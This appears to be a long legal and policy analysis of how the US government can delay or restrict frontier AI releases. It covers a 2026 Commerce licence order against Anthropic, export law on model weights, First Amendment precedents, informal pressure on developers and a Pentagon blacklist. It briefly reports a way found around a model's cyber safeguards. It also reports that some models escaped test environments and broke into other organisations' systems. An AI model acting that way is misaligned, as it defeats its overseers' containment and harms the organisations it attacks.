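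Fable 5 was the public version of the two models, with safeguards meant to block dangerous cyber requests. A few days after its release, someone showed officials a way around them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated the problem and that Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the method exposed only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

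At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such letters tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce often sends them to chip companies about specific Chinese customers, but this one covered every foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls that breadth unprecedented. Commerce gave the company 90 minutes, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone.

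The government did not publish the letter. Bloomberg printed it four days later, and it cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines:

- A section of ECRA, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence where an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

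Neither provision fits the order well. ECRA requires the government to identify emerging technologies through an interagency process with public comment. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler told Congress in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. The other provision deals with particular countries and users, but Lutnick's order applied equally to a Canadian accountant and a Chinese intelligence officer.

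Members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to question the use of export law. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside. Anthropic negotiated instead. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his statement that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols and releases. On 30 June he dropped the requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned the next day with more safeguards, but Anthropic still offered Mythos only to approved American institutions. Anthropic and the government had presumably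 agreed on limits beyond the licence requirement.

Because Commerce gave way a week after Legion sued, an early court ruling on the order became unlikely, and its legality remains open.

### Is a chatbot's answer an export?

The main dispute was whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses its model, since the weights don't move. BIS had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software on someone else's servers was not an export as long as no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown notes that those opinions are still on the BIS website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

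Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also argues from how the EAR treats ordinary programs. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which people can read, but not the object code that computers run, even though a patient engineer can recover much of the source from it. It is therefore hard to see why distillation, which copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers to huge numbers of questions, should make every chatbot answer a controlled release, as Commerce might argue.

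Rozenshtein suggests a stronger theory for the government. The EAR define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use controlled items. Working attack code might qualify, in which case each model answer containing it would be an export. But that theory would cover only particular dangerous answers, while Lutnick's letter restricted the whole model, including harmless uses such as help with spreadsheets.

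### Could the same letter stop an upload?

If an American start-up announced that it would post a powerful model's weights in ten days, and Commerce sent it a letter like the one Anthropic received, the dispute about chatbot answers would not arise. Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export law, since they are the technology itself, and a developer that posts them publicly sends a copy to anyone who asks. Commerce could also easily argue that Chinese military intelligence might be among the downloaders.

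The exemption would become the main obstacle. The government's best argument is that the weights are unpublished technology in the United States until they are uploaded, and section 734.7 covers technology that "has been made available" to the public. On that reading, the developer needs a licence for the upload, and the exemption applies only afterwards.

Commerce's past guidance suggests otherwise. An official Q&A that used to accompany the regulations, reproduced in Chan Robles' *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, states that a scientist needs no licence to send a paper on a controlled subject to a foreign journal, because the EAR do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". Posting weights for anyone to download is the same kind of transaction.

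The structure of section 734.7 also helps the developer. BIS wrote specific exceptions to keep control of encryption software and gun designs that people post online, but it has written none for weights. A court would probably conclude that posting weights takes them outside the EAR, and that an is-informed letter cannot bring them back, since section 744.22 applies only to items subject to the EAR.

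Commerce might instead try section 744.6, which forbids Americans to support foreign military intelligence, even with items outside the EAR. It would have to show that giving a model to the whole world amounts to supporting one particular user, which is a strained argument. Lutnick did not cite the section in June.

Being right might not help the start-up much in the ten days. ECRA exempts most Commerce decisions from ordinary judicial review, so the company would have to argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. Anthropic had strong arguments and lost its newest products for more than two weeks, yet it still chose to negotiate. A small company would be even more likely to wait, particularly if its investors were nervous.

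The letter would be much weaker against someone determined to publish than it was against Anthropic, which only had to suspend a hosted service. A professor or start-up founder who thought the letter unlawful could post the weights in an afternoon and challenge it in court afterwards. Commerce could prosecute, but the weights would already be public. To stop a release, Commerce would also have to know about it in advance, and no rule requires an American developer to announce one.

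### Could Commerce rewrite the exemption?

The published-information exemption is a Commerce regulation, not part of ECRA, so Commerce can change it and has already narrowed it twice.

The gun exception is the closer model for weights. When responsibility for exports of ordinary firearms moved from the State Department to Commerce in January 2020, BIS added a paragraph to section 734.7 about files for making guns. A file that is ready to feed into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool stays subject to the EAR even after someone posts it online. The paragraph covers files that will produce a gun without further skill, but not general writing about gun design. BIS could treat weights in much the same way, since anyone with enough hardware can run them as they are. A paper explaining how the developer trained the model would still be exempt.

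Such a rule would need a control-list entry with a threshold, the removal of the exclusion for published models from that entry, and a new paragraph in section 734.7. The entry already exists as 4E091. BIS would not have to consult the public, because ECRA exempts it from the usual notice-and-comment procedure, and it planned to issue its replacement for the Diffusion Rule without public consultation. Mayer Brown mentions a faster route, a holding category in the control list for items that BIS wants to control temporarily while it decides how to classify them. Agreement inside the government can take longer than the legal steps, as it did with the draft that BIS withdrew in March.

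Once the rule took effect, posting weights above the threshold would count as an export to every country and would need a licence. The rule would be the nearest American equivalent to China's October draft, but stricter, because BIS could refuse a licence, while Beijing proposes to grant licences for open releases automatically.

Developers would challenge it, first on constitutional grounds, because the government would be requiring permission to publish. They would also have a statutory argument. The emerging-technology section that Lutnick cited in June does not let Commerce control technology covered by the exceptions in the emergency-powers law, one of which protects "informational materials". Harvard Law Review treats the EAR as lacking this limit, which is true of the regulations in general but not of controls under this section. Legion made the statutory argument about Anthropic's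 models in its complaint, but it would be stronger for a file that the developer gives away to everyone. Commerce might avoid this argument by relying on ECRA's general powers instead. No court has considered whether weights are informational materials.

A new rule would also leave gaps. Export law does not stop a developer from giving weights to Americans, so a company could offer them to verified citizens and permanent residents, any of whom might then leak them. And the rule could not usefully apply to models already online.

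### The encryption precedent

BIS has long experience with a milder approach. In the 1990s the government restricted exports of strong encryption software, and programmers who wanted to post their code online fought the restriction in court. The government lifted most of it in January 2000. The bureau, then called the Bureau of Export Administration (BXA), let people publish encryption source code if they emailed it the code's location, or sent a copy, by the time of export, according to BXA's rule text. An archived BIS page lists posting to the internet as an example of an export and states that no review was needed.

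The rule has since been relaxed, and the publisher now has to notify the government only if the code uses non-standard cryptography, according to BIS's *§ 742.15 Encryption items*. BIS's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* confirms that the published code is outside the regulations once the publisher has emailed that notice. China's algorithm filing, by comparison, covers a service rather than a file, requires the company to assess its own security, and is complete only when officials accept it.

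The government would have learned almost nothing useful from emails like these about a model that was already downloadable. But BIS could ask for notice before weights are published. For some chips, one licence exception already requires the exporter to notify BIS at least 25 days before shipping. A similar period for weights would give federal testers time to examine the model, as they did with Kimi K3. To make the notice binding, BIS would first have to keep published weights subject to the EAR, as it did with encryption code, and defend that decision in court.

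The government could defend controls on weights with the argument it used for its encryption controls. Section 742.15 states that BIS controls encryption software for its capacity to encrypt, not for the information it contains. That argument fits weights even better, since people value them for what they do and nobody can learn much by reading several trillion numbers.

### Emergency, defence and secrecy laws

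The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president block transactions with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. The Treasury uses it for sanctions, including limits on some cloud services for Russia. But Congress has barred the president from using it to regulate the export of information or informational materials in any format, paid or free. In September 2020 a federal judge in Washington relied partly on that exception when he blocked the first Trump administration's ban on new TikTok downloads. An order against publishing free weights would face the same objection. IEEPA would work better against a private sale of weights to a sanctioned company, because that is a transaction with an identifiable foreigner.

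The Defense Production Act is aimed at supply, and lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers', allocate scarce materials, and demand information from industry. In October 2023, President Biden used the information power to order developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A future president could restore the reporting requirement and so learn of a risky model before its release. But it would be a considerable stretch to read a power to allocate steel or chips as a power to stop a company from giving away copies of a file.

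Secrecy laws are stronger but much narrower. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about designing nuclear weapons or producing their fuel is secret from the moment anyone works it out, even a private citizen with no security clearance, and the government can ask a court to stop its publication. The Act could matter for a model whose weights would reliably reveal nuclear weapon designs, but it doesn't cover a model's ability to break into computers or design viruses.

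The Invention Secrecy Act lets the government order an inventor to keep an invention secret. The government can renew the order each year, and section 734.3 keeps patents under such orders within the EAR. The Act mainly covers inventions in patent applications. Developers do not patent weights, so the patent office has no reason to review them.

### State laws and Congress

State law currently focuses more on disclosure than on restricting developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must report on new models when they release them and tell the state about serious incidents, and the largest must also publish a safety framework. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027. Neither law lets the state block a release.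 In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have forbidden developers to release a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

Even a stricter state law would be an awkward basis for an international agreement, because Washington cannot order California to enforce state law. In December 2025, President Trump also told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

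Congress could settle most of these questions with a short statute. The Remote Access Security Act would not settle them, because it covers foreigners using controlled technology over a network, which is closer to Anthropic's case than to an upload. A 2024 bill, the ENFORCE Act, would have given Commerce explicit authority over exports of AI systems. Its supporters argued that existing law made open models especially hard to control, which is some evidence that they doubted Commerce could control them without new legislation. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill, but it never became law. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed going further by requiring federal evaluation of the most advanced models before developers could deploy them.

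Congress had enacted none of these by the time Kessler testified in July 2026, and he pointed to the president's June order on voluntary testing as the current framework. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler did not name a statute, but answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

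## Would the First Amendment protect the publication of weights?

If Commerce began requiring export licences for published weights, which its rules now exempt, American developers would challenge the change under the First Amendment, which bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech. Courts would probably strike down a vague rule that let officials refuse whomever they liked, but would probably uphold a narrow rule backed by good evidence that a model could do serious harm. No appeals court has ruled on model weights, so these predictions rest on cases about encryption programs, a tool for copying DVDs and files for printing guns. Several regional appeals courts decided those cases, and each court's rulings bind federal judges only in its own group of states.

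### From encryption to DVDs

Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department classed Snuffle as a munition and told him he would need a licence for his academic paper, the source code and a version of the instructions in English, though it later dropped the requirement for the paper. Bernstein sued, and in May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, ruled for him by two votes to one.

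In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Fletcher (1999) reasoned for the majority that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as economists use graphs. The export licensing rules, by then administered by the Commerce Department, were therefore a prior restraint, an official control on speech before it happens, which courts presume unconstitutional. Officials asked only whether an export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", a standard that allows almost any answer. They had 90 days to decide, but referring an application to the president removed the deadline, and a refused applicant could not go to court. Fletcher did not hold that all software is speech, and she left open the status of object code.

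Her opinion no longer has legal force. Chief Judge Hug withdrew it in September 1999 because a majority of the court's judges had voted to rehear the case (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). The government relaxed its encryption rules the following January, and the rehearing never took place. Bernstein's 1997 victory in the trial court remains the leading case on encryption, according to MTSU's First Amendment encyclopedia (*Bernstein v. United States Department of States*), but a trial court's ruling does not bind other judges.

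Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website to show how computers work. The Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed a licence. He could export a printed textbook chapter containing code, but the electronic version would need a licence if it included a controlled program. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), Chief Judge Martin held for the Sixth Circuit that the First Amendment protects source code. He compared it to a musical score, which few people can read but which musicians use to communicate. He treated a program's function as relevant later, when a court weighs the government's reasons for restricting it. The government must show that the harms are real and that its rule will reduce them directly. The court did not decide whether the encryption rules met that test, because they had just changed. Its holding on source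 code still binds federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order to take code offline even though it recognized the code as speech. Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600*, had posted DeCSS, a program that unlocks the copy protection on DVDs. Film studios sued under a copyright law that bans trafficking in such tools, and a judge ordered him to remove the program and his links to it. The Second Circuit agreed that code, even object code, is speech when it conveys information to a programmer, but it found that the copyright law targeted only the program's ability to unlock a disc. The judges compared DeCSS to a skeleton key with a slogan printed on it, which legislators may ban for what it opens even though the slogan is speech. They also stressed that anyone who downloaded the program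 could pass on perfect copies at once, and that the defendants had suggested no milder way of preventing this. The ruling still binds federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and most of its reasoning would apply to weights.

### Files that print guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files from which a 3D printer can make a working plastic pistol with no serial number. It first sued the State Department, and in 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to let it post the files during the lawsuit, without deciding whether they were speech. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts that after the case settled, New Jersey made it a crime in November 2018 to distribute such files to anyone in the state who was not a licensed or registered gun manufacturer.

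The company's challenge failed at the Third Circuit on 12 February 2026. Judge Krause (2026) wrote in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* that the First Amendment does not automatically protect code. Anyone who invokes the amendment must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. A court should consider the kind of code, its purpose, how people use it, who is communicating with whom and what, if anything, the code conveys. She rejected Martin's comparison with music because code, unlike a score, can perform a task without expressing anything. She added that laws against distributing viruses and ransomware do not automatically violate a programmer's freedom of expression. A government lawyer would quote that passage to defend controls on a model that can break into computers.

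The court in Krause did not decide whether gun files are speech, because Defense Distributed had listed its file types and asserted their scientific, artistic and political value only in general terms, without explaining what the files did or conveyed. The company had also declined a chance to add detail. Both sides have since interpreted the ruling in their own favor. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* presents it as confirmation that states may restrict the files, while the Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) attributes it to legal technicalities. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) even describes better prospects for technology companies, since the court confirmed that code can be speech.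 A weights developer would at least know from the ruling to explain in its complaint what the weights do and convey.

The Third Circuit refused in April to rehear the case (Knapp 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). Defense Distributed then asked the Supreme Court to take it, arguing that other appeals courts consider what code does only at the later, weighing stage (The Firearm Blog, *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*). In September the justices told New Jersey to respond to the petition (Edwards 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). If they take the case, they could decide whether a developer has to prove expressive use before a court will examine the government's reasons.

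### Are trillions of numbers speech?

The argument that weights are speech starts from how researchers use them. They download weights to look for flaws, study how a model works inside and build on one another's results, and a written description is no substitute. On this view, weights serve AI researchers as Snuffle's source code served cryptographers. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, and Mozilla made a version of this argument to a Commerce Department agency, saying that export controls on published weights might implicate the First Amendment and hinder scientific dialogue. Rozenshtein (2024) responded to them in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. The Abundance Institute told the same agency in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) that the First Amendment limits the government's power over both the publication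 and the use of open models.

Bartholdi (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that the First Amendment protects AI outputs because Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source. He adds that developers make editorial choices when they select training data and shape a model's guardrails, relying on Moody v. NetChoice, the 2024 case in which the Supreme Court treated social media companies' moderation of posts as editorial judgement. Paradis (2024) also starts from Moody, and argues that laws aimed at language models raise urgent First Amendment questions. Bartholdi's argument is about outputs, but it could extend to weights, because weights embody the developer's editorial choices and a ban on publishing them would stop the developer from distributing its own work. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in thezvi's blog post *The Once And Future Fable #5*, wants lawyers to move past the slogan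 "code is speech" and look for test cases showing that people express themselves by creating, distributing and using frontier AI.

Rozenshtein answers that people use source code to explain ideas to each other, but use weights to make a computer run a model. He points out that anyone who knows basic Python can follow a toy model's source code, while even an expert cannot understand its weights by reading them. Borrowing an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, he argues that handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that does not make the lock speech, since every object conveys information about itself. Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. A limit on weights might violate the rights of people who want to use the model, as a ban on selling a video game would, although most users can reach models through hosted services. Someone might also publish weights to protest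 AI regulation, and the government would then have to justify its rule under the test for restrictions on expressive conduct.

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that no human writes weights, because a training process produces them. Leading experts needed months and a lot of computing power even to begin working out what happens inside a medium-sized model. Scholars who doubt that outputs are fully protected speech would presumably give weights no more protection than outputs. *Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) argues that outputs are not speech because models have no intentions. Salib would give outputs only the weaker protection that covers tools for speaking and listening, such as loudspeakers.

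Human readability is a poor test by itself, because a ban on distributing a digital film would plainly restrict speech even though nobody can read the film's ones and zeros. Rozenshtein makes the stronger argument that a film file plays back the work its maker chose, while weights generate new text, plans and code, including working attacks on software, for whoever runs them. Still, the developer of a general-purpose language model could show far more expressive use than Defense Distributed did, especially if researchers joined the lawsuit. Most courts would probably treat publishing weights as partly speech but allow the government to regulate what the model can do, as the Second Circuit did with DeCSS. A court could also assume without deciding that weights are speech, and ask whether the rule would survive anyway.

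### Three levels of scrutiny

How much that assumption helps a developer depends on the kind of restriction. The tests below apply to rules and formal orders. A developer that gives in to a phone call from an official would have to rely on the coercion cases, such as Bantam Books, Vullo and Murthy.

Courts are most hostile to orders that forbid a particular publication. In June 1971 the Nixon administration went to court to stop the New York Times and the Washington Post from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In New York Times v. United States, the Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers by six votes to three. Justice Potter Stewart would have allowed an order only if disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Justice Byron White noted that Congress had not authorised such orders, which suggests that the government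 would have a stronger case if a statute authorised the order.

In 1979 the government relied on the Atomic Energy Act when it tried to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge in Wisconsin granted an injunction, finding that the article might help another country build a bomb sooner. That September a newspaper in Madison published a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case before the appeals court could rule. *United States v. Progressive* is therefore weak authority, but it shows that a judge may stop the publication of technical information if the feared harm is grave enough. It also shows that an injunction achieves little once somebody else has published similar information.

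A cyberattack is harder to fit into Stewart's test than a hydrogen bomb because someone must first download the model, rent the hardware, choose a target and get past its defences. The trial judge in Corley faced a similar objection about DVDs. He reasoned that once a tool for defeating security spreads worldwide, people will certainly use it, so publication itself is dangerous. His reasoning persuaded the Second Circuit, which quoted it with approval, to focus on the program's function, but it would probably not satisfy Stewart's stricter test without strong evidence about the particular model.

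A licensing system can survive a First Amendment challenge if it has safeguards. In Freedman v. Maryland, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a short, fixed time limit and prompt court review, and made the censor go to court and prove the case for suppression. Fletcher struck down the encryption rules largely because they lacked these protections. In 2002, in a case about permits for events in Chicago's parks, the Court held that a permit system unrelated to what people say needs only clear standards and an effective way to challenge a refusal in court. The government would argue that this looser standard applies to a licence for releasing weights, and developers would argue that Freedman applies.

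When the government restricts speech because of its content, it must satisfy strict scrutiny by showing a compelling interest and using the least restrictive means of serving it. A rule against publishing models that give politically slanted answers would trigger this test and almost certainly fail it. Developers would say the same of a rule based on cyber capabilities, because testers judge a model by the text and code it writes. The government can still win on national security grounds under demanding review. In Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), the Supreme Court deferred to the government's judgement of the danger and upheld a ban on giving even peaceful legal training to designated terrorist groups. But it stressed that people remained free to speak independently of those groups, and a developer that posts weights for everyone is not coordinating with anyone.

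Intermediate scrutiny is the most likely test for a rule aimed at what a model can do. Under this test, the government needs a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and its rule must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. In January 2025, the Supreme Court applied the test in TikTok v. Garland and upheld a law that would ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the law burdened speech. They found that the government could act to keep China from collecting data on 170 million American users, and they accepted the government's prediction of the danger without proof that China had already misused the data.

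That deference would help a government defending a weights rule, since it too would be predicting what foreign adversaries might do. But the TikTok law concerned a foreign company's control of an app, and TikTok could have kept operating under a new owner. A weights rule would stop an American developer from publishing its own work, and a change of ownership would not lift the restriction. The Court also described its ruling as narrow, so a judge could reasonably defer less to the government in a weights case.

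### A licence for models that can attack computers

Suppose Congress required a federal licence before anyone in the United States published the weights of a model shown to aid serious cyberattacks. The threshold might be full control on ten of the 41 browser tasks that British and American testers gave Kimi K3, with ten being an arbitrary figure for illustration. A developer that expected its model to reach the threshold would give a copy to federal testers, who would have ten working days to test it. If the model reached the threshold, the government would have another ten working days to persuade a judge that publication would cause serious harm. If the government missed either deadline, the developer could publish.

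Its narrow scope would greatly improve this law's chances in court. The developer could still publish papers, training code and weaker models, and could sell access to the full model, so researchers and customers would lose only the weights. Congress could not rely on these alternatives alone, because Fletcher held that other means of expression do not justify requiring a licence for speech. But under the intermediate test, they would help show that the law did not burden much more speech than necessary. The threshold would also give developers fair notice, because a model's test score is a question of fact. Krause rejected a vagueness challenge to New Jersey's statute partly because whether a file can program a printer to make a gun is also a question of fact.

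The government would then need evidence that crossing the threshold makes real attacks more likely, since a browser exercise is very different from an attack on a hospital or a power station. A threshold set only by training compute would be much easier to challenge in court, since it would cover large models that are useless to hackers and miss small ones retrained for hacking. Developers would also point to every comparable model already online. If a Chinese company had published one, an American ban would do little to reduce the harm, and Junger requires a rule to reduce it directly. The law would be safer from challenge if it applied only to models clearly more capable than the best public one. Washington has a legal as well as a strategic reason to want Beijing to restrain Chinese developers, because each strong Chinese release weakens the case for an American licence.

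The deadlines and the automatic court hearing would answer the objections that sank the encryption rules. The need for these safeguards also makes a Commerce regulation riskier than an act of Congress. Courts have little power to review Commerce's export decisions, so a licence that Commerce created alone could repeat the flaw that Fletcher criticised. A licence would probably fail if officials could refuse it whenever they thought refusal was in the national interest, or if they could keep a developer waiting indefinitely. It would also be at serious risk of failing if they asked about a model's political views. An order with no published standard, like Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic, would be among the weakest legal means the government could choose for stopping an upload.

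Instead of requiring a licence, Congress could make it a crime to publish weights above the threshold, as New Jersey did with gun files. Courts usually reserve the term "prior restraint" for orders and permits, so a criminal ban might escape the strictest presumption of invalidity, but it would still have to pass one of the scrutiny tests. Developers would have to judge for themselves whether a model was above the threshold, and a cautious developer would hold back models that the law allowed.

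Even an unconstitutional rule could delay a release if the developer obeyed it while suing. Bernstein had sued by mid-1995 and won in the trial court, but the order protecting him was on hold when the Ninth Circuit ruled in 1999. Defense Distributed still screens out unlicensed New Jersey residents eight years after the state acted. A developer would ask for an emergency order allowing it to publish during the case, and courts can move fast, as they did over the Pentagon Papers. But a judge who wrongly allowed the upload could not recall the weights, whereas an order wrongly blocking it could be lifted later. The Fifth Circuit gave a similar reason in 2016 for keeping the gun files offline while Defense Distributed's case continued.

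## How far can Washington press a developer without a law behind it?

American officials can delay a model without a licence rule or a court order if its developer agrees to wait. They can ask, offer or cancel contracts, or hint at consequences. This is jawboning, or official pressure on a private party to do what the government has not ordered by law, or could not. In 2026 it seems to have delayed at least one set of hosted models. Nobody has shown that it stopped an American developer from publishing weights, and the administration has shown little interest in trying.

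### A voluntary review

President Trump made his main request to developers in Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June and published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, uses a classified test of cyber skills to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

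Companies had bargained over the terms. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026) write in *New AI Executive Order* that the White House pulled an earlier version at the last moment, after technology executives had gathered for the signing. Officials with the power to impose a waiting period would probably not have accepted a third of the time in their own draft.

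The section on frontier models ends with a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or prior approval for publishing or releasing new models. But the disclaimer covers only that section, so officials keep whatever powers they have under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department imposed its licence requirement on Anthropic.

Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* describes the review as "technically voluntary" and also as the federal government's most far-reaching venture into the AI market so far. It notes that even President Biden's 2023 reporting order did not encourage developers to hand over their models. Ramkumar (2026) reports in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that industry executives think skipping the review would be risky, particularly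 if safety concerns came up afterwards.

OpenAI's behaviour that summer is consistent with this. Officials asked the company to limit the early release of GPT-5.6, and Ramkumar wrote in August that OpenAI had delayed its latest class of tools while the administration completed its testing framework. The company had other reasons for caution, since it and Anthropic had just disclosed that some of their models had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay came from the request. But delaying a hosted model does the developer little harm, because it loses some weeks of sales and can launch as soon as officials are satisfied.

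### Why open models stayed outside the testing programme

On 4 August, White House officials described the testing framework to the leading companies in a closed meeting. They have not published it, and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that they had no plans to. Every account of it therefore comes from unnamed people, and the accounts differ over whose open models are exempt.

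Ramkumar reported in the Wall Street Journal that the exemption covered open models made by American companies, and that only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability would go to the government before release. Bloomberg's sources said in The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* that officials had exempted Chinese rivals' open-weight models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), citing three sources in Politico's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, wrote that the policy would not apply to any open-weight models.

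Politico's version is the most credible because it is consistent with both of the others. If the programme leaves out every open model, it leaves out both Nvidia's and Moonshot's, and each set of sources may have mentioned only the half that interested them. The exemption may not last, because according to Xinhua, open-weight models could still face review later if their capabilities jumped.

Washington loses little by exempting Chinese models, because Moonshot was never going to send its unreleased models to the NSA and CAISI can test them after release. It loses more by exempting American models. Federal testers would have had up to a month with a model before its weights became public, and that would have been the government's only regular advance notice. The American open models of 2026 were well behind the closed ones, so officials may have judged that testers would find little.

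The exemption also fits the administration's stated policy. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models and called the choice between open and closed release "fundamentally up to the developer". In July 2026 the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told reporters that the president's vision depended on "securing and bolstering our open-source ecosystem", as Semafor reported. The following month he told a conference in Las Vegas that open-source AI had a "tremendous role" and that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours.

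According to The Straits Times, some other officials have considered restricting open-weight models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was among those who objected. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory reviews of open and closed models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed an independent regulator that would give companies a large say over safety reviews. Semafor quoted an unnamed senior official who left open the possibility of executive action on Chinese open models. But while Cairncross's view prevails, an official who threatened an American company for publishing weights would contradict the White House.

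### The September accord and the investigation

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court, as NDTV Profit reported.

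Those terms concern how a company checks itself, and none of them would prevent it from releasing weights. Most of the signatories publish some weights, but smaller firms that release open models, such as Thinking Machines, have not signed.

The next day Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported that an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, had confirmed an industry-wide investigation. Axios reported that it had been under way for weeks, so some of the companies may have known about it when they signed the accord. No report connects the investigation to the accord or to a planned release. But an agency can demand documents for months before it has to prove anything, which gives a company under investigation a reason to cooperate with requests from other officials.

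### The Pentagon's blacklist

The harshest informal pressure of 2026 came from the Pentagon, which wanted Anthropic to remove restrictions on the use of its AI rather than add them. In July 2025 the company had won an agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into the department's work. Its usage policy for military customers prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon demanded a contract allowing "all lawful uses", and Anthropic dropped most of its limits but kept those two.

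At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to lift the restrictions on its service. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might tamper with government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide the service without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On the 27th Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

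Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws. Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in California on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) held that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and that the company should have had a hearing first. The government's only written justification was a four-page memo, dated after two of the three measures. Officials had also acted inconsistently with the claim that Anthropic was a saboteur, since Hegseth had just proposed treating it as essential to national security and the department kept negotiating with it after the ban. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes.

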